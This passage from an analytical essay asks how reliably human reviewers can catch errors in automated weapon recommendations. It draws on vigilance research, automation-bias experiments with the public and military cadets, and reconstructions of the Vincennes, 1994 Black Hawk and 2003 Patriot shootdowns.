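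Some experimenters have given volunteers false feedback about their misses. Schwark and colleagues told people that they had missed targets in some images that contained none, and the volunteers became readier to report a target. Kunar and colleagues exaggerated the number of misses in a simulated mammogram task and reversed the usual tendency to miss rare targets, so that people became too willing to see cancer. Rewards can also reduce this tendency, according to *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023). Deceiving a weapons crew about its record would be risky, because the crew might find out and then distrust accurate reports too.

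Employers can also plant test cases. Airport security systems can add the image of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag, and a military system could insert deliberately wrong recommendations. The evidence that this improves detection is mixed. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting extra cases with cancer worked no better than having two people read each image, but a second reader is already a substantial safeguard, so the comparison was demanding.

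Gawron (2019), in *The Watching*, a review for the research organisation MITRE, is sceptical about most of these remedies outside the laboratory. Feedback, motivation, accurate estimates of how common signals are, and regular sample signals all reduce the decrement, but Gawron considers them hard to provide in real operations. Adding false signals can teach people to ignore real ones. Adding a second person is only a partial remedy, because both people may stop paying attention. Gawron cites mid-air collisions in which both the pilot and the air traffic controller failed to notice the danger.

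Even the advice on how to train operators is contradictory. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that people who train with frequent signals do better afterwards, even when signals become rare. Gawron reports that such training makes detection decline more steeply during a watch, because new operators expect more signals than they get and gradually adjust. Both could be right, since trained operators might start at a higher level and then lose more of it during the watch. A few realistic exercises, with long stretches in which nothing is wrong, would show whether a crew's advantage lasts.

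Most remedies that help people catch rare errors make them more willing to object, so a strike reviewer would veto more valid strikes as well as more wrong ones. If the reviewer in the earlier example had drifted from a catch rate of 62% to 50% because of a stricter criterion for objecting, restoring the original criterion would catch 12 more of every 100 errors but also veto about 470 more of the 9,900 valid strikes. A commander who considers a wrong strike 50 times worse than a lost valid one should accept that trade.

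### From the laboratory to a weapons crew

Laboratory studies probably exaggerate the decline over time. Volunteers are usually beginners with nothing at stake, and Gawron notes that experienced operators show a smaller decline. Simple tasks may also be unusually bad for attention. In several studies by Adams and colleagues, people who monitored 6 to 36 sources for hours showed little or no decline, although they still missed many signals.

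Gyles and colleagues found something similar in a task more like modern screen work. Volunteers imagined they were monitoring a computer network for attacks. Every 1.5 seconds, four numbers appeared, and the volunteers judged whether the combination showed normal or malicious activity. Over 12 minutes, the 180 people in the analysis went from lapsing on 5% of trials to 7%. They also got better at judging the numbers, and their overall detection rate hardly changed. However, one in five trials was an attack, so the targets were not rare, and 12 minutes is a short shift.

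Laboratory studies may understate the effect of rarity because their targets are not rare enough. Most of the low-prevalence conditions in Caruso and colleagues' analysis had targets in 2–5% of images, and few studies went below 1%. Mackworth's volunteers saw a signal every minute or two, whereas the supervisor of a very reliable weapon might not see a single misidentification in an entire deployment. Larger drops in prevalence produced larger shifts in criterion, so there is no reason to expect the effect to stop at 1%, but these studies do not show how large it would be at 1 in 10,000.

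Soldiers also have to watch while short of sleep, in heat and noise, and sometimes in fear. Motivation may not make up for this. The radar observers over the Bay of Biscay missed submarines even though they knew that a submarine they missed could go on to sink Allied ships.

The kind of weapon also matters. An analyst reviewing proposed targets at a desk works much like a radiologist, with still images, a steady flow of cases, and time to look again. The main worry there is the prevalence effect. A missile-defence crew may watch a nearly empty screen for days and then have to judge several tracks within a minute. That crew faces the vigilance decrement and then immediately time pressure, a combination that few laboratory tasks include.

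Militaries could use their own records to measure how much reviewers' attention declines during a watch. They would need to log each recommendation, how long the reviewer had been on duty, what evidence the reviewer opened, and whether they approved it, then compare catch rates early and late in the watch. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 62% to 50% at the usual 5% significance level, analysts would need about 260 machine errors from each part of the watch. If 1 recommendation in 100 is wrong, they would have to collect more than 50,000 recommendations, which is one reason to plant test cases instead of waiting for real mistakes.

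Finding out which recommendations were wrong is harder. Unless investigators also check a random sample of the approved strikes that nobody complained about, the records will list the errors everyone missed as correct engagements, and the catch rate will look better than it is.

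## Judging a machine's recommendation within seconds

Even an alert reviewer who expects mistakes needs time to find them. In 1911 the psychologist Henmon asked people which of two nearly equal lines was longer, and found an orderly relation between how long they took and how often they were right. *The speed-accuracy tradeoff* (Heitz, 2014) reviews the century of research since that experiment and reports that monkeys, bumblebees and house-hunting ants also trade accuracy for speed. Someone reviewing a strike may have to favor speed because the target is moving or a missile is already on its way.

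### How evidence builds up

The leading explanation is that people take in evidence as a stream of noisy samples and keep a running total. If they can take as long as they like, they answer when the total reaches a threshold. A lower threshold gives faster answers but more mistakes. If there is a deadline, they have to answer based on the total they have when time runs out.

*Mixed Human-Robot Team Surveillance* (2013) applies this idea to a surveillance operator who must decide by a deadline. In its model the total drifts at an average rate of μ per second if one answer is true and −μ if the other is true, while random noise of strength σ pushes it about. After T seconds the two averages are 2μT apart. The noise has grown more slowly, to a standard deviation of σ√T, because random errors partly cancel. Sensitivity is the distance divided by the standard deviation:

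d′ = 2μT ÷ σ√T = (2μ/σ) × √T

Quadrupling the viewing time therefore doubles d′, provided the samples are independent. This growth eventually levels off. Tsetsos, Pfeffer and colleagues (2015), in *Action Planning and the Timescale of Evidence Accumulation*, discuss two possible reasons: early evidence may leak away as new evidence arrives, or people may decide and stop collecting it. A still photograph also contains a limited amount of information.

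Suppose the reviewer from the earlier payoff example, who has a d′ of 1.5 and catches 62% of errors, needs 60 seconds per recommendation to reach that d′. With only 20 seconds, d′ falls to 1.5 × √(20/60), or 0.87, and the catch rate falls to 36%. Disputed press reports said that some approvals in Gaza took about 20 seconds.

| Viewing time | d′ | Catch rate | False vetoes, as a share of correct recommendations |
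|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 1.5 | 62% | 11% |
| 20 seconds | 0.87 | 36% | 11% |
| 10 seconds | 0.61 | 21% | 8% |
| 5 seconds | 0.43 | 9% | 4% |

Under those payoffs, the reviewer should veto when the evidence is at least about twice as likely if the recommendation is wrong as if the target is valid. For a typical wrong recommendation, this ratio is about 3 after 60 seconds but only about 1.5 after 20 seconds, which is too low to justify a veto. The reviewer needs 36 seconds to have an even chance of catching an error.

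Reviewers given 20 seconds wrongly veto recommendations at the same rate as reviewers given 60, but they miss far more errors. A commander who only counted vetoes would hardly notice the additional missed errors.

These figures come from a model, not from measurements of real reviewers. Most of the evidence for the model concerns much shorter times. *Temporal integration is a robust feature of perceptual decisions* gives the usual range as hundreds of milliseconds to seconds, so applying the square-root rule to a full minute is an extrapolation. Even within a few seconds, people may gain less than the rule predicts. In *Non-monotonic Temporal-Weighting Indicates a Dynamically Modulated Evidence-Integration Mechanism*, 13 volunteers compared the brightness of two disks, and their accuracy rose from 72.9% after one second to 79.6% after three. Perfect averaging would have raised it to about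 85%. If cutting the time to a third reduced the strike reviewer's performance only as much as it reduced the volunteers', the catch rate at 20 seconds would be 47% instead of 36%.

Simulations in *Differentiating between integration and non-integration strategies in perceptual decision making* show that an observer who relies on a single snapshot, or who waits for one extreme sample, does better with longer viewing, up to a plateau. Improvement with time therefore doesn't prove that people are averaging the evidence.

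The model could also overestimate how well operators perform under short deadlines. Checking a target takes separate steps, such as opening a second camera feed or calling someone near the road. If the second feed takes 25 seconds to load, an operator with a 20-second limit never sees it.

### Reconsidering a simulated decision to kill

In the model, the reviewer knows how reliable the machine is and weighs its advice correctly. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook, Holman and colleagues tested what people do when they have no way of knowing how reliable the machine is.

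Experimenters showed volunteers pictures of civilians, including children, and of the destruction caused by a drone strike. The volunteers then flew a simulated armed drone to 12 destinations. At each one they saw eight aerial photographs for 650 milliseconds apiece, four marked with a symbol for enemies and four with a symbol for civilian allies. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the volunteers said whether it had shown enemies or civilians and how confident they were. A robot gave its own answer, the volunteers answered again, and then they either fired a missile or withdrew.

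The robot disagreed with half of the first answers, regardless of whether they were right.

| | 135 students, in a laboratory | 423 adults, online |
|---|---|---|
| First identification correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Identification reversed after the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Decision to fire or withdraw went against the first identification, after the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Final identification correct, after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

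The large fall in accuracy is partly a result of the study's design. The students' initial answers were right 72% of the time, and the robot objected regardless of whether they were right, so about 72% of its objections were wrong. Students who often deferred to it were therefore bound to become less accurate.

Students who changed their answers had been less confident at the start, averaging 49 out of 100, compared with 66 for those who held firm. Their confidence hardly changed when they gave way, so they seem to have deferred without being convinced. The online volunteers rated the robot as better at the task than themselves, although it had introduced itself as fallible and they never learned whether it had been right. The experimenters had programmed it to agree with them on the practice trial.

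Deferring to a better judge is sensible when one's own evidence is weak, but the volunteers misjudged how good the robot was. They still had some sensitivity, since they were more likely to reverse a wrong first answer than a right one.

They were also less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than to change "enemy" to "civilian". A reviewer in a position to veto a wrongful strike would see a civilian where the machine has labelled an enemy, so an average over both kinds of disagreement probably overstates how often people would give way in that situation.

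Holbrook and colleagues did not try to imitate real targeting. The volunteers were not taking part as trained operators, and they saw each photograph only briefly but did not have to decide quickly. The symbol had disappeared by the time the robot spoke, so they could not check it again, as a reviewer with a live video feed can.

### Seven or ten seconds per aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including Russia, China, Japan and the United States. Respondents judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's from details such as the shape of its wings and tail. They first practised on five aircraft without a time limit, learning after each whether they were right. They then had 10 or 7 seconds to judge each of ten more, with parts of the aircraft hidden.

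After most of these first answers, the respondents received advice, which they could follow or ignore. The experimenters said it came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing and training. The advice was randomly right or wrong, regardless of how they described its source.

People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. Horowitz and Kahn were mainly interested in how this depended on knowledge of AI. With the AI adviser, the estimated chance of switching was 20% for people with the least knowledge, familiarity and experience, rose to 25% for people with some, and fell to 16% for those with the most. They liken this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they understand.

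The hump is modest, and the statistical model behind it explains very little of who switched. Switching also isn't necessarily automation bias, because good advice can lead a person to abandon a wrong answer. The survey shows more clearly that people rely on advice when they are unsure. Those who got every practice aircraft right later switched after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who got none right. Harder rounds raised switching by about 3 percentage points, but they combined less time with better-hidden aircraft, so the survey can't isolate the effect of time pressure.

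Even with unlimited time and a clear view, respondents got an average of 2.65 of the five practice aircraft right, or 53%, when guessing would have given 50%. So most of them could barely do the task, and someone with a d′ near zero has no good way to tell right advice from wrong.

### Cadets and the public

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports results from 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers, who completed the same test in May 2025 for a small amount of course credit. It compares them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The analysis covers only the easier rounds with AI advice, because in the harder ones a hidden feature could make it impossible to check whether the advice was right.

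Cadets switched to a wrong answer after wrong advice in 3.9% of those rounds (20 of 516), and the public did so in 9.0% (143 of 1,592). Kahn and colleagues count these switches as automation bias. They count keeping one's answer after correct advice as algorithm aversion, and found it in 44.4% of the cadets' rounds and 45.1% of the public's. On these figures, the cadets were misled less than half as often as the public but were about as likely to reject correct advice.

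Both sets of percentages are easy to misread because their denominator seems to include every easy round with AI advice, and the advice was correct in about half of those rounds. The regression in the same study used only the 870 rounds with wrong advice and complete data. After adjusting for age, sex, practice score, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI, it estimated the chance of following wrong advice at 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. These rates are about twice as high because they exclude the rounds with correct advice.

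Even those percentages include people who had made the same mistake as the machine before it advised them. They had no correct answer to abandon, so they could not count as biased. Cadets got 77% of the practice aircraft right and the young public 52%, which gives a rough idea of how many such people there were.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to a wrong answer, share of all easy rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
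| Switched to a wrong answer, share of rounds with wrong advice (regression) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Same, counting only people whose first answer was right (estimate) | 11% | 35% |
| Final answer agreed with the wrong advice, share of rounds with wrong advice (estimate) | 31% | 66% |

The last two rows assume that people's first answers were as accurate in the timed rounds as in practice, which is probably generous. The final row is the most relevant to a veto, because a reviewer who independently mistakes a friendly aircraft for an enemy lets the machine's error through just as one who gives in to its advice does. A low rate of automation bias therefore doesn't guarantee a high catch rate. In the final row, the cadets caught about 69% of the machine's errors and the public 34%.

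A bigger problem is that the figures for algorithm aversion apparently include everyone who kept their answer, even if it was right from the start and the machine agreed with it. If correct advice came in half the rounds, aversion in 44% of all rounds would mean that people rejected correct advice nearly 90% of the time, which is implausible. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the machine from confidence in a first answer.

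If the practice scores are a fair guide, about 87% of the cadets' supposed refusals were answers that were already correct, compared with 58% of the public's. The similar figures of 44% and 45% therefore don't show that the two groups treated correct advice alike. The cadets may have been less averse to good advice as well as less prone to follow bad advice.

### Better eyes or a different criterion?

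Much of the cadets' advantage seems to come from greater sensitivity. If people favoured neither answer, the cadets' 77% correct in practice corresponds to a d′ of about 1.5, and the public's 52% to about 0.1. The cadets could tell the aircraft apart, so they could weigh their own judgement against the machine's advice, which the public mostly could not do.

The regression seems to be only weak evidence against this explanation. It adjusted for practice scores and the cadets still did better, but those scores were based on just five aircraft. Someone who gets 77% right on average will score three or fewer out of five about a third of the time, so the adjustment may have removed only part of the difference in skill.

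The cadets also seem to have used a different criterion. They changed their answers about half as often as the public did, and they responded to the adviser's credentials. They switched in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" and in 4.6% when it was still in testing, while the public switched in 11.7% and 11.4%. A rational reviewer would give more weight to a better adviser. The credentials were meaningless, because both advisers were right half the time, but the cadets had no reason to suspect this.

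Both groups treated the algorithm and the human analyst similarly. Cadets switched after 6.5% of the AI's recommendations and 6.1% of the analyst's, while members of the public switched after 12.1% and 11.1%. At least in this task, apparent automation bias may be mostly a general tendency to take advice. If so, putting a human analyst's name on the recommendation would not make the reviewer much more critical of it.

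### When the machine speaks first

In all the target-identification experiments above, people answered before they heard the machine's answer, but a targeting reviewer usually gets the recommendation first. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) compared the two orders with and without a timer.

Volunteers in the experiment prescribed medicines for imaginary aliens by applying a list of logical rules to each alien's symptoms. An AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one about 20%, and a wrong one about 20%. The experimenters measured over-reliance as the share of inferior and wrong recommendations that the volunteers agreed with. In the timed condition, a clock counted down from 60 seconds for each alien, but volunteers could take longer.

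| Order, in the experiment with 316 people | Over-reliance without a timer | Over-reliance with a timer | Average time per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's recommendation first | 41% | 59% | 76 seconds, falling to 41 |
| Own answer first | 36% | 44% | 79 seconds, falling to 55 |

People who saw the recommendation first rejected 59% of poor recommendations without time pressure and 41% with it. Their overall accuracy fell only from 77% to 74%, because the AI was right often enough that accepting more of its poor recommendations had little effect on the total. An organisation that measured only speed and overall accuracy would conclude that the timer had nearly doubled output with little loss of accuracy.

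Swaroop and colleagues explain the result by anchoring, the tendency to start from the first piece of information and adjust away from it. People in a hurry stop adjusting sooner. The explanation is similar under the running-total model if the machine's recommendation starts the total closer to "approve", since a short look seldom produces enough evidence to bring it back.

This effect of time pressure was not consistent. In an earlier experiment, Swaroop and colleagues tested the same 159 people with and without a timer, and over-reliance rose only from 51% to 56% with the timer, which could easily be chance. Volunteers who had worked with the timer kept their hurried habits after it was gone, so the untimed periods were a poor comparison. If weapon crews do the same, a crew that has trained on missile barrages may also rush its decisions about targets when it has plenty of time.

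Asking reviewers for their own judgement before showing them the machine's label could help keep the label from anchoring them. This takes more time and requires an interface that hides the label at first, so it may be worthwhile only for some people. Swaroop and colleagues could predict from the first half of a session who would over-rely on the AI in the second. On hard puzzles under time pressure, answering first raised the over-reliers' accuracy from 55% to 70%, while the others did about as well either way. A military could look for the same pattern of over-reliance in simulator records before assigning anyone to review strikes.

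The default also matters. Swaroop and colleagues cite work by Cao and colleagues in which people answered first, then saw the AI's advice. When they had less time to reconsider, they usually relied on the AI less, presumably because keeping an existing answer takes no effort. The same inertia would make an operator on the loop less likely to use the veto, because the system proceeds unless the operator intervenes.

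### Studies with military personnel

In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025) studied 36 active-duty US personnel with formal training in finding threats on the sea floor. The participants searched sonar images in four sessions while staying awake for more than 24 hours. In three of the sessions, software highlighted possible targets, but it sometimes marked harmless objects and sometimes missed real threats.

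The highlighting did not make participants better at detecting threats. Their detection did not decline as they tired, but their confidence became a poorer guide to whether they were right, they grew more confident in their false alarms, and they trusted the software less.

Smith and colleagues wanted to learn whether the software would keep tired operators' performance from declining, but their design can't show this because the only session without the software took place while everyone was alert. The loss of confidence as a reliable guide to accuracy could matter more for a veto than for a search. In the drone simulation, people resisted the robot when they felt sure and deferred to it when they didn't. This protects against a machine's errors only if people are more likely to be right when they feel sure.

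In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) studied people who had worked with an adviser for longer. For three months, 62 US military cadets worked through command exercises, 41 with a robot adviser and 21 with a human one. They then faced a hypothetical choice about how many soldiers and how many civilians to sacrifice in a war. After the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, even at the expense of civilians, 30 of the 62 changed their answers (49% of those with the robot and 48% of those with the human). When the adviser then recommended the opposite, 28 of those 30 changed again.

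This dilemma has no correct answer, so it can't be used to calculate a catch rate. Also, no group answered repeatedly without advice, and some people change their minds just because they are asked again. Still, military education did not make these cadets hard to sway, and, as at West Point, whether the adviser was a machine made little difference.

### Does training solve the problem?

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI can make officers better calibrated users of it, but say their study can't prove this. The West Point result is good evidence that the public's performance is a poor guide to what trained people will do, and it counts against using surveys of the public as proof that soldiers will approve a machine's recommendations without scrutiny.

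But the study compared groups that differed in much more than training. West Point selects its students. The cadets were 72% male and the public sample 43%, and the public came from nine countries. Fewer than half of the cadets invited took part, and those who did may have been keener than people answering an online survey. The public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, with the arrival of ChatGPT in between. Within the study, people who knew more about AI were no less likely to follow its wrong advice, which is awkward for the idea that AI education made the difference. (A straight-line estimate could miss the hump that Horowitz and Kahn found.)

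The test also left out most of what makes a veto difficult. It took a median of 12 minutes, too short to reveal much about fatigue. The cadets had no chance to correct the machine when it gave no advice, so the study could not measure errors of omission, such as failing to notice a school because the software gave no warning. Half of the advice was wrong, so the results are a poor guide to how many errors the cadets would catch if only 1 recommendation in 100 were wrong.

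Training might help by teaching operators to recognise the machine's typical mistakes, which would raise their sensitivity, or merely by making them more suspicious, so that they stop more errors but also more valid strikes. A good test would distinguish these two effects. A written order to object more often could achieve the second for much less money.

To settle the matter, experimenters would need to randomly assign serving operators to either a course on supervising the machine or an equal amount of ordinary instruction. All would then review recommendations from the same system, with the machine's label on the screen from the start and 20 seconds to judge each one. One recommendation in 100 would be wrong. Other groups would have 60 seconds, start at the end of a night shift, or work with a machine that was wrong half the time, as in the cadet study. A few scenes would contain a protected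 building that the software had failed to mark. The experimenters would count both the wrong recommendations that operators caught and the correct ones they vetoed.

Such a trial is feasible. If each operator reviewed 100 recommendations, one of them wrong, a session at 20 seconds per recommendation would last just over half an hour. About 57 operators per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the model's, between a 62% catch rate at 60 seconds and 36% at 20 seconds. Detecting a smaller benefit from training, such as a rise from 36% to 50%, would take about 195 operators per group. If the trained group caught more errors without making more false vetoes, the training would have improved their judgement. If both increased, the experimenters would have to check whether the operators had become better at recognising errors or only more willing to veto.

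## What friendly-fire and mistaken-identity shootdowns show

Military investigators have reconstructed several mistaken shootdowns almost minute by minute, so we can see how trained crews used a machine's information when lives depended on it. The investigators often had to work out who made the first mistake, which matters here because a human veto can only stop an error that the machine has made. In some of the best-known cases, the machine's data were correct or people identified the target by eye.

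The last column of this table separates the machine's false alarms, which a crew could have caught, from false alarms by the crew itself.

| Incident | What the machine indicated | What the people had to go on | Time to decide | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USS Vincennes, 1988 (Iranian airliner) | A climbing aircraft, with a transponder reply that both civil and military aircraft use | The same data, mistaken reports of a descending F-14, a flight schedule, radio calls | 7 minutes from take-off | False alarm by the crew |
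| US F-15s, 1994 (two US Army helicopters) | Radar contacts with almost no friendly reply | A brief look from close range | About 8 minutes from first contact | False alarm by the pilots |
| Patriot, March 2003 (British Tornado) | An incoming anti-radiation missile | The machine's label and no friendly reply | Perhaps a minute | False alarm by the machine, missed by the crew |
| Patriot, April 2003 (US Navy F/A-18) | A ballistic missile that did not exist | The machine's label, with launchers on standby | Very short | False alarm by the machine, missed by the crew |
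| USS Gettysburg, 2024 (two US Navy F/A-18s, one hit) | Unknown contacts, while the friendly-identification system was failing | Other data held across the group of ships | Enough, according to investigators | False alarm by the crew after an identification aid failed |
| Kuwaiti air defences, March 2026 (three US F-15Es) | Not established | Not established | Not established | Mistaken engagement, machine's part unknown |
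| US aircraft, December 2026 (US F-16) | Not established | Not established | Not established | Inquiry open |

### The airliner that a crew took for a fighter

On 3 July 1988 the US Navy cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian military aircraft also used. Seven minutes later the cruiser fired on the airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. The cruiser's captain, Will Rogers, believed the plane was an Iranian F-14 fighter.

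The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft by radar and displays them to a team in a control room. People soon suspected that Aegis was at fault. The Los Angeles Times' *Aegis Malfunctioned a Month Before Iran Air Disaster* reported that the system's radar had broken down in the weeks before the shootdown, but that sailors had repaired it. It also reported that Rogers said he had relied on the system's information.

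The ship's recordings contradict that explanation. In his first public account, Admiral William Crowe, the head of the US armed forces, said that Iran Air Flight 655 was diving, outside its normal air corridor, at more than 500 miles per hour. The Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the aircraft was climbing, inside the corridor, at 400 to 475 miles per hour (Fogarty, 1988, *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655*). The Los Angeles Times compared the two accounts in *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

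The crew also misremembered the aircraft's transponder signal. Identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment sends a coded radio query, and a transponder on the aircraft replies in one of several modes. Crew members reported a Mode II reply, which only military aircraft give, on a code they associated with Iranian F-14s. According to Snopes, every console showed Mode III, which both military and civilian aircraft use, and none showed Mode II.

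Aegis did not misidentify the airliner, but its data did not rule out a fighter, which can also give a Mode III reply and climb after take-off. On the recorded evidence, Rogers had an ambiguous contact. Mistaken reports of a Mode II reply and a descent made it look like an attack.

The crew did look for evidence that the aircraft was harmless. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, a sailor checked the published flight schedule but did not find the flight, partly because the room was dark, Bandar Abbas and Dubai were in different time zones, and the airliner was late. The ship also made seven radio calls on military and civilian emergency frequencies, but none on the air traffic control frequencies that an airliner would have been most likely to answer. Failing to find a flight or get an answer is strong evidence of a threat only if a harmless aircraft would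 probably have passed the check, and an airliner could easily have failed either one.

Rogers was also dealing with a jammed forward gun in those seven minutes, and he ordered a turn so sharp that loose objects flew across the control room. He knew that a year earlier the crew of the frigate USS Stark had failed to stop an attack by an Iraqi jet, and 37 sailors had died. A captain with that in mind would probably demand less evidence before firing.

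The frigate USS Sides had much the same information as the Vincennes. The Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655* reports that the Sides identified the aircraft as non-hostile seconds before the Vincennes fired. This shows that the evidence could support a correct judgement, at least for people who were not in a gun battle, but the identification came too late to stop the launch.

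Nobody has fully explained why the crew thought a climbing aircraft was descending. *The Vicennes incident*, a paper from the Naval Postgraduate School, examines the possibility that people confused two computer-assigned track numbers, one for Flight 655 and one for another aircraft nearby. If so, the system could have displayed the right altitude for each aircraft while the crew read the wrong one. That would be a fault in how people and machine exchanged information, which better classification software would not have fixed.

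To avoid the Vincennes shootdown, the crew needed to trust the machine's data over their own belief. This is the opposite of a human veto, in which a person overrules the machine, so the shootdown is a poor example of people obeying a mistaken machine.

### Helicopters identified by eye

On 14 April 1994 two US Air Force F-15s were patrolling the no-fly zone over northern Iraq when their radar picked up two slow, low-flying aircraft. They were US Army Black Hawk helicopters carrying officers and civilians from the allied mission the fighters were there to protect. The F-15s' identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment received almost no friendly replies, partly because the helicopters were using the wrong code for the zone.

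The lead pilot flew past for a closer look. He mistook the helicopters for Hinds, a Soviet-built type that Iraq flew, and asked his wingman to confirm. The wingman replied that he saw two helicopters, and the lead pilot took this as confirmation. About eight minutes after the first radar contact, the pilots shot both helicopters down, killing 26 people.

A trained pilot misidentified the helicopters while looking directly at them in daylight, and no software had proposed them as a target. The Black Hawks' external fuel tanks made them look more like Hinds, which have stubby wings. The wingman was supposed to check the identification independently, but he answered a different question from the one the leader thought he had asked. Controllers in a radar aircraft overhead had followed the helicopters earlier that morning but did not warn the fighters.

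The base rate also favoured a friendly identification, because allied helicopters flew in the zone regularly and Iraqi pilots seldom risked it. But the F-15 pilots did not know that any Black Hawks were there that morning, so they could not weigh the base rate properly.

People have often misidentified targets without a machine's help. By the US military's count, friendly fire killed 35 of the 148 Americans who died in battle in the 1991 Gulf War, about 24%. The analyst Larry Lewis has named misidentification as a leading cause of the civilian casualties inflicted by American forces in Afghanistan.

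Such figures are evidence against assuming that human decisions are safe. But neither they nor friendly fire's share of all casualties measures how often people misidentify targets. If friendly fire causes a quarter of an army's deaths, its soldiers may be bad at telling friend from enemy, or the enemy may be too weak to kill many of them. In 1991 the enemy's weakness was certainly part of the explanation. Some friendly fire, such as a shell that falls short, also has nothing to do with identification. A fair comparison with a machine would require knowing how many times soldiers examined a friendly or civilian target and how often they judged it hostile.

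### Patriot and the second look

Patriot is a ground-based US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Its operator is in the loop in semi-automatic mode and on the loop in automatic mode. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) describes how the Army came to rely on the automatic mode. Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who had worked with air defence systems for more than 35 years.

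Patriot's engineers adapted that mode from Safeguard, which the Army had built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower, in crowded airspace where objects are harder to tell apart. When the Army first fielded it in 1984, crews were instructed not to use automatic mode. But ballistic missiles arrive too quickly for a person to control each step of an engagement, and in the 1991 Gulf War crews switched to automatic to fire at Iraqi Scuds. Anecdotal reports described close calls with friendly aircraft. Hawley says the Army was nevertheless too pleased with Patriot after the war, and then reduced its crews' training and experience.

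In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, Patriot software classified a returning British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The Patriot crew fired, believing they were defending themselves, and killed both airmen. A British inquiry found that the Tornado's identification friend or foe (IFF) system had not been working. The software and the crew both lacked the IFF reply that would have marked the aircraft as friendly, so their errors were correlated.

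Commanders responded by having batteries put their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready, which in principle restored human control over firing. Hawley reports that the commanders wanted a "second look" before any engagement.

The second shootdown happened under the new procedure. Electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director, an officer who coordinated several batteries, ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only for them to prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. Near the end of its flight, the interceptor switched on its seeker. There was no ballistic missile, and the interceptor destroyed a nearby US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot.

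The director had approved an engagement without realising that the order amounted to permission to fire. Being better at spotting false tracks would have helped only if the director had known this. The models of a reviewer used so far assume that "approve" and "veto" do what the reviewer thinks they do, which was not true in this case.

There was still a chance to abort the interceptor in flight. An Army board decided that the evidence available at the time justified aborting it and recommended a reprimand for the director. Hawley considers the board's judgment hindsight bias, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do, and he doubts that the launch crew knew they had hit an F/A-18. The crews' situation was close to what Elish called a moral crumple zone.

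*The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) attributes the friendly engagements to misclassified tracks in a system running in a "fully automatic, operator-monitored mode". Hawley had warned of the problem in an unpublished 1992 version of the paper. He recalls that a technical specialist on the Army's investigation told him that version had predicted everything that happened. This is his own testimony, but it fits the laboratory research on long watches, which was already well developed by then.

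Hawley's main conclusion is that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. American air defences had for years been required to have "positive human control", but nobody had clearly defined the term, and he thinks the requirement had little effect on how the Army designed or used them. Officials could claim to meet it with little more than "a warm body at the system's control station".

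After 2003, the Army added more oversight of decisions to fire, included similar incidents in training, and taught operators to question the system's classifications. Yet Hawley wrote in 2017 that the same kinds of mistake still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, particularly when events departed from the script. Training had not become much longer, and operators still moved on before they were proficient. He wants crews to practise on difficult cases, which could raise their sensitivity, and to accept that the system makes mistakes, which would change their criterion.

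### Forty-one thousand friendly flights

Hawley counts the two shootdowns among 11 Patriot engagements in the 2003 war, so 18% of the engagements were mistakes. Even a fairly accurate system could produce a share that high, because friendly flights far outnumbered enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported nine enemy ballistic missiles and about 41,000 flights by American and allied aircraft, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each missile.

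If the system raises an alarm for all nine missiles, and for a share f of the friendly flights, then

share of alarms that are true = 9 ÷ (9 + 41,000 × f)

| Friendly flights that set off an alarm | False alarms in 41,000 flights | Alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 410 | 2% |
| 0.1% | 41 | 18% |
| 0.022% | 9 | 50% |
| 0.005% | 2 | 82% |

For at least half of the hostile calls to be right, the false-alarm rate can be at most about 0.02%, or roughly one in 4,600 friendly flights. The classifier in the earlier example, with a d′ of 3 and a midway criterion, would have raised about 2,700 false alarms. A classifier with the same 93.3% hit rate would need a d′ of about 5 for half of its hostile calls to be right.

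The last row matches what happened in 2003. Two mistaken engagements in 41,000 flights is an error rate of about 1 in 20,000 flights, but almost one in five engagements was a mistake. A manufacturer could truthfully quote the first figure even though a pilot would have good reason to worry about the second.

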